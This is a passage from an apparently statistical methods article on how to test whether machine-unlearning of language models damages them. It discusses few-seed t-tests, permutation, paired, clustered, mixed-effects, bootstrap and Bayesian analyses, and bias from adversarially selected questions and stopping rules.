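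*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model and found that accuracy varied between seeds by about 4.4 percentage points. Detecting the largest effect in the study, 6.3 points, with 90% power would have required about 11 seeds per group, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have required about 40. Seed variation exceeded the effect of every change to the data or training recipe, so the researchers had to withdraw five conclusions they had already written down. But all three seeds produced a model that reasoned in Greek every time, so a single seed would have correctly shown which language the model reasoned in.

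### Tests that need no bell curve

The t-test assumes that scores are normally distributed, which nobody can check with three values. A permutation test avoids this assumption by counting how many rearrangements of the data give a result at least as extreme as the real one. With very few seeds, however, there are too few rearrangements to produce a small p-value.

Suppose a laboratory has three unlearned models from each of two methods. There are 20 ways to divide the six scores into two groups of three. Even if every score from one method is lower than every score from the other, the actual division and the one that swaps the two groups are equally extreme. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10.

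When the scores of three unlearned models are each compared with a fixed score, such as the original model's, the test flips the signs of the differences instead. If unlearning had no effect on average and the results were symmetric, each drop could just as easily have been a gain of the same size. Three differences have eight possible combinations of signs, and the two most extreme are all drops and all gains, so the p-value cannot go below 2/8, or 0.25.

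| Seeds | Smallest p, two groups of this size | Smallest p, flipping signs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

A sign-flip test needs at least six seeds to reach the usual cut-off of 0.05, and with six seeds, all the differences must have the same sign.

On the latent set, the t-test with three seeds gave a p-value of 0.004 for GPT-4o mini. The sign-flip test would give 0.25 for the same three models, even if all three scores were far below the original. The t-test can go lower because it assumes the drops follow a bell curve, under which three similar, large drops would be very unlikely without a real effect. With only three seeds, its p-value depends heavily on that assumption.

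Running an ordinary t-test on ranks instead of scores does not get around the limit. When de Winter tried this with two groups of three, complete separation gave a p-value of 0.021, although it happens by chance in 10% of experiments. The false-positive rate was therefore 9.9%, about twice what it should have been.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with random rewards, uses sign-flip tests on differences between paired training seeds, with 32 seeds in its larger comparisons. It points out that the test requires the differences to be symmetric around zero or the two members of each pair to be interchangeable, and that a mean difference of zero is not enough. Occasional severe damage would make the differences asymmetric.

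### When some runs collapse

Scores of 6.6, 6.6 and 2.5 for the three unlearned models would fit the published results, but so would many other sets, such as 7.6, 5.2 and 2.9. In the first case, two models would have lost about 0.7 points each and the third 4.8, so the average drop of 2.1 points would greatly overstate the damage to two models and greatly understate the damage to the third.

Other published figures are compatible with this pattern. GPT-4o mini graded 24.22% of the unlearned models' answers on the adjacent set as 1. If all these answers came from one of the three models, about 73% of that model's answers received a 1. The model that GAKL damaged in the main experiment had almost the same share, 75.2%, and scored 2.255. But the 24.22% would also fit two damaged models that split the failures.

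If one model did collapse on the adjacent set, the damage would have to be concentrated on questions close to the forget set. The three models averaged 6.62 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.70 for the original. Their standard deviation was 0.47, so none of them can have scored much below 6.0.

Collapse could come from small differences in when a run stops. In the main experiment, Ko and colleagues graded the LLMU model at three points in training:

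| Training steps | Harmful answers on the forget set | Judge score, adjacent set |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54% | 7.155 |
| 600 | 4% | 7.012 |
| 740 | 0% | 3.447 |

Nearly all the damage came in the last 140 steps. If such sudden damage begins at different times for different seeds, some runs will stop just before it and others just after, and few will end with intermediate damage. This is only a possible explanation for the three repeated runs, because those runs adjusted all the weights and used a much lower learning rate.

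Two-peaked results do occur in language models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, reset part of its final layers at random and trained it further, 80 times with different seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, one cluster of models scored near 0% on MMLU because it had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, while another scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. With more than 20% MMLU data, all 80 models scored around or above 25%.

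The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so marking answers right or wrong does not fully explain the clusters. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) builds on this work with ten seeds at each of five Pythia model sizes. It links sudden gains in ability to the moment when a model learns the attention patterns a task requires. Both papers study how models gain abilities, but nobody has run a comparable number of seeds to study how unlearning removes them.

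Zhao and colleagues report the probability of a successful run separately from the average score of successful runs. Unlearning researchers could likewise report how often a run collapses and, separately, how much damage occurs in the other runs. They would need to fix the cut-off for a collapse in advance. A company that can test a model before release may care most about the collapse rate, because it determines how many runs the company should expect to discard.

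Three seeds are too few to estimate that rate precisely. One collapse in three runs gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 91%. If the true rate were one in three, three runs would show no collapse 30% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse would require eight runs at that rate, or 29 if the rate were one in ten.

The t-test can be badly misleading when only some runs collapse. Suppose a third of LLMU runs score about 2.5 and the rest about 6.6, so the true average loss is 2.1 points. Three seeds that include both kinds of run give a large standard deviation and a non-significant result. But 30% of the time, all three runs score about 6.6. Scores of 6.5, 6.6 and 6.7, for example, would give a p-value of 0.006 and a 95% confidence interval for the loss from 0.5 to 1.0 points. That interval is narrow but excludes the true average, and the three scores would show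 no sign that a third of runs collapse.

### The argument over very small samples

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether to run a t-test on so few observations. According to de Winter, Sidney Siegel, who wrote an influential 1956 textbook on nonparametric statistics, held that researchers with samples as small as six should not use a t-test unless they know the exact form of the distribution.

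de Winter found no fundamental objection to the t-test even with two observations per group. When the data came from normal distributions with equal variances, the false-positive rate stayed close to 5%. The price is low power, so the effect has to be very large. With groups of three, de Winter considers the test safe for normally distributed data if the difference is at least six standard deviations.

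The latent set meets this condition, since its drop is almost nine times the standard deviation between seeds. The drop on the adjacent set is less than one standard deviation.

In de Winter's simulations, the one-sample t-test gave false positives 15.3% of the time with three observations from a strongly skewed distribution, and 13.9% of the time with 15. Rare collapses in unlearning experiments would also produce a skewed distribution, so adding a few more seeds may not make the p-value trustworthy.

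The tests can also mislead when they compare a small, variable group with a larger, steadier one. With two observations from the variable group and five from the steady one, Student's test gave false positives 27% of the time and Welch's test 10%. A laboratory would be in this position if it unlearned a model twice and compared the results with five low-compute generation runs of the original.

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks learn by trial and error, had a similar debate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. A t-test comparing the groups gave a p-value of 0.0016, although they differed only in their random seeds.

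Colas and colleagues got the same kind of result with another algorithm, with a p-value of 0.031. One such result could be bad luck, so they also estimated the false-positive rate by repeatedly splitting 42 runs at random. With five runs per group, the rate was slightly above the nominal 5% for Welch's test and about 10% for a bootstrap test, which resamples the observed runs. They recommend Welch's test, a stricter cut-off than 0.05 and more runs than a power calculation gives.

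In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) advise against significance tests altogether. They recommend reporting confidence intervals and the full distribution of scores instead, even with only three to ten runs per task. They also recommend the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores. It is a poor measure of damage because it could leave out every collapsed run if fewer than a quarter of runs collapsed. Their bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs, so replacing the p-value with an interval does not make up for having too few seeds.

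In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. About two thirds of the results failed a test for normality. On one task, 30% of runs failed completely, but these runs fell outside one standard deviation of the average. The average learning curve matched no individual run.

Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile and showing every run. They accept that percentiles are less accurate when each run takes a lot of computing, as with large language models, but argue that even five runs are better shown individually than reduced to a standard deviation. They also found that ordinary image classifiers varied much less than reinforcement learning agents, so their results may not carry over to unlearning. Lanyon and colleagues' five gradient-ascent results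 on TOFU covered nearly the whole range of outcomes, which suggests that some unlearning methods vary more like the reinforcement learning agents.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they address different questions. De Winter tests whether a t-test keeps its nominal error rate in small samples, which it often does. The reinforcement learning researchers are concerned with what readers need to know when runs differ widely, and a p-value is not enough for that. Publishing the average for each of LLMU's three models would have added one line to a table and shown whether one of them had collapsed.

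### Exaggerated drops and missed damage

When an experiment has low power, the results that reach significance tend to exaggerate the effect. This happens because estimates from small studies scatter widely around the true effect, and the larger ones are more likely to pass the test.

Under the power table's assumptions of a standard deviation of 2.37 and a true average drop of 2.09 points, about 15% of experiments with three seeds would find a significant drop. Those drops would average about 3.3 points, which exaggerates the true drop by more than 50%. With 13 seeds, the significant drops would average about 2.3 points.

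The problem is worse for small effects. If the true drop were half a point, the significant drops found with three seeds would average about 2.4 points, nearly five times the true size. About a quarter of all significant results would show an improvement instead of a drop.

A significant result from a small sample is also more likely to be a false positive. De Winter gives an example in which half of all tested effects are real and each real effect is one standard deviation. With two observations per group, only 65% of significant results reflect a real effect, compared to 95% with 100 per group.

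Not every significant result from three seeds is inflated. On the latent set, the drop is so large compared with the spread that almost any three seeds would have reached significance, so selecting for significance would inflate it very little. The search that chose the questions is a separate source of exaggeration. Inflation from selection is more of a concern in papers that try several methods or benchmarks with three seeds each and highlight the one significant drop.

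Low power also makes a non-significant result weak evidence that unlearning did no damage. If LLMU really lowered the average by 2.09 points, about 85% of three-seed experiments would find no significant difference, so a p-value of 0.27 is an ordinary result even for a method that does serious damage. Colas and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues both warn against reading such a result as evidence of no effect. A claim that unlearning did no damage needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the loss is smaller than a limit fixed in advance.

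## Tests that compare the same prompts before and after

The t-tests on the running example all used one average per run. But the original model and the unlearned models answered the same 161 prompts, so each prompt also has its own score before and after unlearning. A paired test uses the differences between these two scores. It can detect much smaller losses than a test that treats the grades as two separate sets, but its result applies only to the particular unlearned model that wrote the answers.

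### Pairing removes differences in difficulty

Grades vary from prompt to prompt partly because some prompts are harder than others. A hard prompt tends to get a low grade from both models, so subtracting one grade from the other removes most of the effect of difficulty. The standard error then depends only on how much the drops vary:

drop on a prompt = score before − score after

SE = standard deviation of the drops / √(number of prompts)

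Here are invented grades for six prompts, from easy to hard:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6.0 |
| Unlearned model | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5.0 |
| Drop | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

Welch's test on the two rows of grades gives a standard error of 1.29, a t of 0.77 and a p-value of 0.46. The grades in each row vary so much that a one-point gap looks unremarkable. The drops, however, have a standard deviation of only 0.63, so the paired standard error is 0.63 / √6, or 0.26. This gives a t of 3.9 with 5 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.012.

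Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing whenever two language models answer the same questions, and shows what the gain depends on:

paired SE² = SE before² + SE after² − 2 × correlation × SE before × SE after

The correlation measures how much the two models do well and badly on the same questions. If it is 0.5 and the two standard errors are equal, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but the formula gives a half.) Unlearning may weaken the correlation. If it ruins answers to easy and hard questions alike, the original model's grades poorly predict the unlearned model's, and pairing reduces the variance only slightly.

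### Related prompts and small sets of prompts

A paired test still assumes that the prompts are independent. The adjacent set may violate this assumption, because Ko and colleagues wrote up to four questions from each harmful text. An unlearned model that fails a question about one chemical from a text about bombs may well fail a question about another chemical from the same text.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each group of related questions before squaring them:

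clustered SE = √[sum over groups of (sum of the group's deviations from the mean drop)²] / number of prompts

If the deviations within a group tend to have the same sign, they add up and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model, compared with 0.44 under the assumption that all questions are independent.

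Ko and colleagues don't publish grades for individual prompts, so nobody can calculate the paired standard error from their paper. But the limits of the grading scale are enough to find its largest possible value. In their main experiment, the average fell from 7.261 to 3.453 after one run of LLMU, a drop of 3.81. The following calculation is not in the paper:

1. A single drop must lie between −9 and 9.
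2. With a mean of 3.81, the variance of the drops is at most (9 − 3.81) × (3.81 + 9), or about 66.5.
3. The standard error is therefore at most √(66.5 / 161), or 0.64, and t is at least 5.9.
4. Groups of up to four related questions can at most double the standard error, to 1.29, which leaves a t of about 3.0.

Even in this worst case, the p-value is about 0.005, so the drop is significant for this unlearned model no matter how its grades were distributed across the prompts.

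Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent values follows a roughly normal distribution, even if the values themselves do not. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that relying on the theorem is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated benchmarks in which each answer is either right or wrong. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The clustered intervals were also unreliable with small sets of related questions.

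Using the t-distribution partly corrects the problem for averages of judge scores. In the six-prompt example, it gives a p-value of 0.012, while the normal distribution would give 0.0001.

The problem is more obvious for percentages near zero. None of the original model's 161 answers received a 1, so the usual normal interval for the percentage of 1s runs from 0% to 0%, as if there were no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples. The Wilson interval here runs from 0% to 2.3%.

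The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements these methods for paired and clustered comparisons of language models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a check that runs the whole analysis on two samples from the same model. In an unlearning experiment, this would mean comparing two sets of answers from the original model. If the test often finds a difference between them, something is wrong with the test.

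### More prompts do not add runs

Miller also gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a given drop. For 80% power at the usual cut-off, it is:

prompts = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the true drops + answer variance before / K + answer variance after / K) / drop²

K is the number of answers each model gives to each prompt. The true drops are the drops we would measure if each model answered every prompt an unlimited number of times.

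All three variances in this formula concern two fixed models. More prompts reduce the effect of all three, and more answers per prompt reduce the effect of the last two. The formula has no term for variation between unlearning runs, so the result describes only one unlearned model, however many prompts a researcher adds. Treating the prompts as runs would be pseudoreplication.

### K-Bench: 600 pairs from three seeds

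*K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests unlearning in agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a database search. The test uses personal details of 5,000 invented people. After unlearning, the agent should no longer reveal the details of 1,000 of them but should still answer questions about the other 4,000. A detail counts as revealed if it appears anywhere in the agent's visible output, including its reasoning and search results.

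Each query has a yes-or-no result before and after unlearning. The standard paired test for such data is McNemar's test, which ignores every query whose result stayed the same. If unlearning has no effect, the remaining queries should be equally likely to change in either direction, like tosses of a fair coin. If ten queries changed and nine of them went from yes to no, the p-value would be 0.02, the probability of a split at least as uneven as nine to one in ten tosses.

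For most of their tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the benchmark's main model, they pooled 200 queries from each of three seeds into 600 pairs. They grouped the tests into two families, one for the people to be forgotten and one for the people to be retained, and corrected each family for the number of tests it contained. The retain family measures damage, but they print p-values only for the forget family. The published percentages are sometimes enough to infer a retain test's result.

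One method, labelled Cha, cut the share of retained details that the agent revealed from 73.7% to 18.3%, a drop of 332 queries out of 600. McNemar's test must give a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁰, whichever queries changed.

StaR, a filter on the agent's reasoning, lowered the share only from 73.7% to 70.0%, a drop of 22 queries. If 22 queries were losses and none were gains, the p-value would be about 0.0000005. If 100 were losses and 78 were gains, it would be about 0.12. The two percentages are the same in both cases, so a paper that reports a paired test should also report how many pairs changed in each direction.

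Yu, Jiang and colleagues do not state which steps they repeated for each of the three seeds, so it is unclear what these p-values mean for a fresh unlearning run. The agent always chooses its most likely next word, so the seeds do not control the sampling of its answers. Results for the untreated agent still differ between seeds, so each seed probably draws a new set of queries. If only the queries change, all 600 pairs come from one unlearned model. If the unlearning is also repeated for each seed, the pairs cover three models, but McNemar's test ignores the differences between them.

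Those differences can be large. One of the methods, MLP-probe, alters the model's internal activations as it generates text. When the secrets were in a database, it lowered the average leakage score from 0.872 to 0.231, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.392, larger than the average, because the agent broke down completely with some seeds and leaked as before with others. Scores of 0.68, 0.01 and 0.00, for example, would give about the same average and standard deviation.

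If the 600 queries were independent, the drop would be at least 20 standard errors. With the seed as the independent unit, the drop is 2.8 standard errors and the p-value is 0.11. Neither calculation is in the paper, and the second assumes the untreated agent's score is fixed. This example concerns forgetting, but pooling would hide differences in damage in the same way.

The benchmark ranks twenty published methods using a single seed, with 200 queries about people to be forgotten and 200 about people to be retained. Yu, Jiang and colleagues repeated some runs and found that leakage differed by up to 4 percentage points between them. However, they repeated only methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, so this does not show how much a method that retrains the weights would vary.

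### GRACE: ranking three methods on every question

*GRACE* introduces a way of choosing the forget and retain sets from a large body of text. It compares this method with RASLIK, which also uses the model's gradients, and with a search for texts with similar meaning. It tests all three methods on each of the 16 combinations of four unlearning algorithms, two models and two datasets, which gives three unlearned models to compare per combination. A judge graded the models' answers to the same held-out questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

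The Friedman test extends pairing to three or more methods. With three methods, the analyst ranks the three answers to each question by grade, with 3 for the best. If the methods are equally good, their average ranks should all be close to 2. The Nemenyi test then compares the methods two at a time and adjusts for the number of comparisons.

GRACE had an average rank of 2.17 for how well answers preserved the correct information, against 1.94 for RASLIK and 1.89 for the similarity search. The Friedman test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁶, and comparing GRACE with each of the other two methods gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁶.

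These tests treat every question in every combination as an independent block. With 200 questions per dataset, that makes 3,200 blocks, but they come from only 16 sets of three models. According to the paper, its means and standard deviations are "across multiple runs", but the standard deviations in its model utility table match the spread between the two datasets. For example, GRACE's utility scores with SimNPO on the Llama model were 0.57 and 0.48, which give exactly the 0.525 ± 0.064 in the table. There is no sign that anyone repeated an unlearning run with a new seed.

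The published average grades make it possible to repeat the Friedman test with fewer, larger blocks. The last two rows below are recalculations:

| What counts as one block | Blocks | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One question in one combination | 3,200 | below 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| One combination of algorithm, model and dataset | 16 | 0.0003 |
| One combination of model and dataset | 4 | 0.07 |

The middle row is the best guide to what would happen in a new unlearning run. Each of the 16 combinations required its own unlearning runs, so luck in any one run could affect only one combination, and GRACE had the highest average in 13 of them. This is good evidence that its advantage is not due to one lucky seed, although it comes from different settings rather than repeated runs of the same setting.

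The last row matters more to someone who plans to select new data. For each model and dataset, all four algorithms used the same selected texts, so one lucky selection could have helped in four combinations at once. GRACE came first in all four blocks, but four are too few for a firm conclusion.

Ranks also omit the size of a difference. The Friedman test gives GRACE the same rank on a question whether it wins by one point or by eight. GRACE's average grade for preserving answers was 2.2 points above RASLIK's with GradDiff, an algorithm that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. With the other three algorithms, it was 0.4 points above on average.

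### One drop per seed

The simplest way to respect both prompts and runs is the usual remedy for pseudoreplication, a t-test on one average drop per unlearning run.

For the adjacent set, with GPT-4o mini as judge, the paired test gives the same p-value as before, 0.27. Pairing makes no difference at this level because the average of the drops equals the drop in the averages. All the runs used the same prompts, so differences in prompt difficulty did not add to the spread between runs.

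Pairing helps at this level only if each run starts from a different original model, whose own scores the researcher can then subtract.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model analyses all the individual drops at once and estimates how much of their variation comes from each source. For unlearning seed s and prompt i, it can be written as:

drop(s, i) = μ + a(s) + b(i) + e(s, i)

Here μ is the method's average damage. The seed term a(s) shows how much more or less damage one run does than the average run, and the prompt term b(i) does the same for prompts. The remainder e(s, i) includes sampling noise and any tendency of a particular run to damage a particular prompt. The model treats all three terms as random draws with a mean of zero. With S seeds and n prompts, the estimate of μ has this variance:

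variance = seed variance / S + prompt variance / n + remaining variance / (S × n)

In the running example, the seed variance is about 5.6, so the first part is 5.6 / 3, or 1.87. Even if the average damage varied between prompts by as much as 3 points, the second part would be only 9 / 161, or 0.06. Doubling the number of prompts would therefore make almost no difference.

The model requires prompt-level grades from each run, which Ko and colleagues did not publish. But it can be used when some grades are missing, and it can show whether different runs damage the same prompts.

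Three seeds give only a very rough estimate of the seed variance, but some software takes p-values from the normal distribution, which doesn't account for this. For the adjacent set, that would give a p-value of about 0.13 instead of 0.27. If the method did no damage on average, such a test would still find a significant difference about 19% of the time. The standard Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger corrections for small samples reduce the degrees of freedom to about 2. If every run answers every prompt, the corrected test gives almost the same result as a t-test on the three averages.

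### The two-level bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed data. Sellam and colleagues, who released 25 copies of BERT, developed a version for experiments with several seeds, called the Multi-Bootstrap. It works as follows:

1. Draw as many seeds as the experiment had, with replacement, so that some may appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw the test prompts in the same way.
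3. Calculate the average drop for the chosen seeds and prompts, keeping each before-and-after pair together.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Like the mixed-effects model, the bootstrap requires every individual grade, but it does not assume a bell curve. It works well with 25 seeds, but three are too few. Drawing three seeds with replacement has 27 possible ordered outcomes, and one of them picks the most damaged model three times. That outcome has a 3.7% chance, more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end. If variation between prompts is negligible, the interval therefore runs from the smallest of the three drops to the largest.

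Such an interval contains the true average only 75% of the time, assuming that the drops are independent and equally likely to fall above or below it. The interval misses when all three drops fall on the same side, which has a probability of 2/8. For a harmless method, the false-positive rate would be 25% instead of 5%.

If the three unlearned models scored 6.6, 6.6 and 2.5, the bootstrap interval for the loss would be 0.7 to 4.8 points, which excludes zero, but the t-test interval would be −3.8 to 8.0.

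### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical Bayesian model can use the same equation as the mixed-effects model, but it also requires a prior distribution for each unknown quantity, including the spread between seeds. The prior describes what the researcher considers plausible before seeing the data. The model produces a probability distribution for the average damage, so the researcher can state how likely it is that the method lowers the score by more than, say, half a point. The UK AI Security Institute has released HiBayES, a framework for applying such models to AI evaluations.

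With three seeds, the answer depends heavily on the prior for the spread, which can be thought of as information from earlier runs of similar methods. The table below shows 95% intervals for the average loss on the adjacent set, calculated from the rounded results for GPT-4o mini. The calculation treats the original model's score as fixed, assumes that drops follow a bell curve and uses no prior information about the average loss itself.

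| Prior information about the spread between seeds | 95% interval for the loss |
|---|---|
| None | −3.8 to 8.0 |
| Five earlier runs with a standard deviation of 2 points | −0.9 to 5.1 |
| Eleven earlier runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points | 0.7 to 3.4 |

Without prior information, the interval is the same as the t-test's. The last prior makes the damage look certain, but only because it assumes that LLMU runs are usually much more alike than these three were.

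Real earlier runs could justify a prior that narrows the interval, if they measured the same thing. The latent set would be a poor source for that prior, even though it comes from the same experiment, because the three models' scores varied far less on it than on the adjacent set.

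## Choices that can produce a significant drop

A correctly calculated test can still mislead because of choices researchers make before they have any scores to test. They choose the prompts, when to stop the unlearning, what to compare it with, and how many tests to run. Any of these choices can produce a significant drop or make a real one look larger.

### Prompts chosen because a model failed on them

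Ko and colleagues found the latent set with reinforcement learning. Llama-2-7B, an open language model, wrote questions, starting from the adjacent set and TruthfulQA. An unlearned model answered them, and a judge turned each answer into a reward for Llama-2-7B. A valid question earned the maximum reward of 10 if the answer was gibberish and less if the answer was better. Invalid questions earned nothing. This reward trained Llama-2-7B to write the questions that the unlearned model answered worst.

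Only questions that earned a 10 were kept. For LLMU, 1,837 questions met this condition, and 350 remained after filters for validity, overlap with the forget set and variety. Many of them, such as how to keep one's teeth healthy, have nothing to do with drugs or weapons. The LLMU model averaged 1.129 on these questions, and 89.4% of its answers received a 1.

A low average on that model is partly due to selection, because the set includes only questions the model failed once. Some failures may have been bad luck, and those should disappear when the model answers again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *The need to control for regression to the mean* gives the example of patients with extreme blood pressure readings, whose next readings tend to be closer to average even without treatment.

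Suppose a model writes gibberish in a random 5% of its answers, whatever the question. A search that tries 10,000 questions and keeps every failure will collect about 500, with an average score of 1. If the model answers those 500 questions again, it will fail on only about 25.

Most of the LLMU model's failures, by contrast, seem to be stable. The model had answered all 350 questions with gibberish during the search, and about 313 of the answers graded for the results received a 1. However, the paper doesn't say whether these were fresh answers, and the judge had different instructions for the search and for the results.

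Neuroscientists argued over the same problem in 2009. A brain scan measures activity in about 100,000 small cubes called voxels. Researchers often picked the voxels that responded most to an experiment, then used the same data to measure how strongly they responded. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues called this circular analysis, or double dipping. In one demonstration, they selected voxels using all the data and could then tell from brain activity which task a person was doing, and which kind of object they saw, more than 90% of the time. Random numbers gave equally good results. When they selected voxels properly, accuracy fell to chance for the task but only to about 75% for the kind of object, which was still above chance.

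They found at least one such analysis in 42% of 134 brain-imaging papers from 2008, though they did not think all those papers' main claims were wrong. A year later, in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, five researchers with differing views agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of an effect's size. One of them, Thomas Nichols, added that the bias shrinks towards zero as the true effect grows relative to the noise. This is probably why fresh answers would change the LLMU model's score so little.

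The five also agreed that new scans of the same people count as independent data for a conclusion about those people, but that a conclusion about the population requires new people. Similarly, fresh answers from one unlearned model are enough for a conclusion about that model, but a conclusion about unlearned models in general requires newly unlearned models.

The search also found very bad answers in every model that Ko and colleagues tried it on, even those that did well on the adjacent set:

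| Model searched | Adjacent set | Latent set from its own search |
|---|---|---|
| LLMU, step 400 | 7.155 | 1.712 |
| LLMU, step 600 | 7.012 | 1.270 |
| LLMU, step 740 | 3.447 | 1.134 |
| LLMU with earlier failures in the retain set, round 1 | 6.149 | 1.137 |
| Round 2 | 2.447 | 1.060 |
| Round 3 | 4.658 | 1.086 |
| LLMU after repair with ordinary training | 7.491 | 1.460 |
| LLMU after repair with a KL penalty | 7.233 | 2.250 |

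The adjacent score varies by five points, while the latent score barely moves. The latent score therefore mainly shows how well the search worked and is a poor guide to a model's overall damage. The paper reports no search against the original model, so we don't know how low its latent score could go. The closest substitute is the model in the last row, whose adjacent score was almost the same as the original's. The search still found questions on which that model averaged 2.25. But the model had been through unlearning and may have kept some hidden damage, and the repair had trained it on the adjacent questions.

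The reward also did not depend on the original model's answers, so the search could favour questions that are hard for any model. The original model scored 5.883 on LLMU's latent set, compared with 7.261 on the adjacent set.

The search was meant to show that hidden failures exist, and selecting the questions does not undermine that purpose. One confirmed case is enough, and a model that answers a question about healthy teeth with a remark about raw fish clearly has a problem. But because of the selection, 89.4% is not the share of ordinary questions whose answers LLMU ruins. The selection also makes the larger drop on the latent set unsurprising, although Ko and colleagues present it as a finding.

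Each method had its own latent set, so the latent scores can't be used to rank the methods either. Using one set for all methods might not be fair, because questions selected against one model can be unusually hard for related models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) raises this concern about models that share a pretrained base.

### Did the seed study search again?

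Ko and colleagues do not say whether they repeated the search for each of the three models in the seed study. Their results suggest that they used one latent set, taken from another model, for all three. The following arithmetic is not in the paper.

GPT-4o mini, as judge, gave the nine sets of answers an average of 2.36, with a standard deviation of 0.38. That spread is too small for any of the three models to have averaged below about 1.8. But the four searches against finished LLMU runs in the table all gave averages below 1.2.

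If the original model answered a single set of questions three times, 300 is the only set size up to 350 that fits the percentages of answers graded 1. LLMU's own latent set had 350 questions, but NPO's had 300. The original model scored 6.217 on NPO's set, close to its 6.25 in the seed study. The seed study may therefore have reused the questions found for NPO, though a new search could also have yielded 300 questions.

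If the set did come from another model, the seed study is close to the neuroscientists' remedy. The newly unlearned models received a 1 for 61.3% of their answers, compared with more than 80% when each method's model was tested on its own latent set. The questions still caused many failures in the new models, but fewer than in the models used to find them. Some of the difference may come from the change to full-weight training.

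Regression to the mean might also explain part of an apparent repair. Ko and colleagues added 600 latent questions to the retain set and ran LLMU again. On those questions, the average rose from 1.109 to 2.247, and the share of 1s fell from 89.7% to 62.0%. They attribute the improvement to the added questions. But the models in the seed study had almost the same results on their latent questions, 2.36 and 61.3%, with no reported repair. Ko and colleagues would need another LLMU run with the old retain set and a new seed to separate the two explanations.

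A researcher can measure the loss without this bias by choosing the questions first, then unlearning new models and reporting only their scores. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measures the bias by subtracting the accuracy on 600 held-out questions from the score on the questions used for selection.

Testing selected questions on new models does not make the questions typical. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) describes a search for rewritten prompts that make a language model fail, in which the outcomes were revealed only after the search was frozen. The model failed 20.02% of the time on the final selection, compared with 2.49% on low-risk controls. According to the paper, these rates do not estimate how common failures are among unselected rewrites. Estimating how common failures are after unlearning would require a random sample of the questions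 people ask.

### When the unlearning stops

The adjacent set avoids this selection problem, but its score depends heavily on when the unlearning stops. The stopping rule for the main LLMU run required zero harmful answers, and nearly all the damage came between steps 600 and 740, while the share of harmful answers fell from 4% to zero. If the rule had allowed 5% harmful answers, the reported damage could have been 0.25 points instead of 3.81.

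With 50 samples in the forget set, 4% is two answers, assuming one answer per prompt. Chance can easily produce that difference. If harmful answers occur independently and their true rate is 4%, a check of 50 answers will find none up to 13% of the time. A check that finds none is also compatible with a true rate of almost 6%. So the evidence that the model became safer between the two steps is weak, while the adjacent score fell by more than three points.

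Chance variation in this check could therefore affect whether a run stops before or after the steep decline. The paper doesn't report when the three runs in the seed study stopped, so readers can't tell whether differences in stopping time explain their spread.

The stopping rule is reasonable because a model that still gives harmful answers has not finished unlearning, and comparing methods after the same number of steps would favour whichever had forgotten least. Ko and colleagues also chose the stopping point based on harmful answers rather than damage. But their result is for LLMU with this stopping rule, and a laboratory using a different rule could find much less damage.

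Reporting several stopping points would show how the result depends on when training stops. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) divides one pass through the training data into four equal steps and evaluates the models on forgetting and retention. Researchers could plot damage against the share of harmful answers for each seed, and choose in advance which point to use for the main test. Checking more answers per prompt would make the stopping decision depend less on luck.

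### A drop that forgetting did not cause

Unlearning is a form of further training, which can make a model worse even when the goal is not to make it forget anything. The learning rate may be too high, or the new data too narrow. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks a model's weights during training, can also contribute. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) analyses unlearning with random labels and separates the side effects of weight decay from those of training on the forget set. The side effects of training on the forget set are larger for inputs that the model represents similarly to that set.

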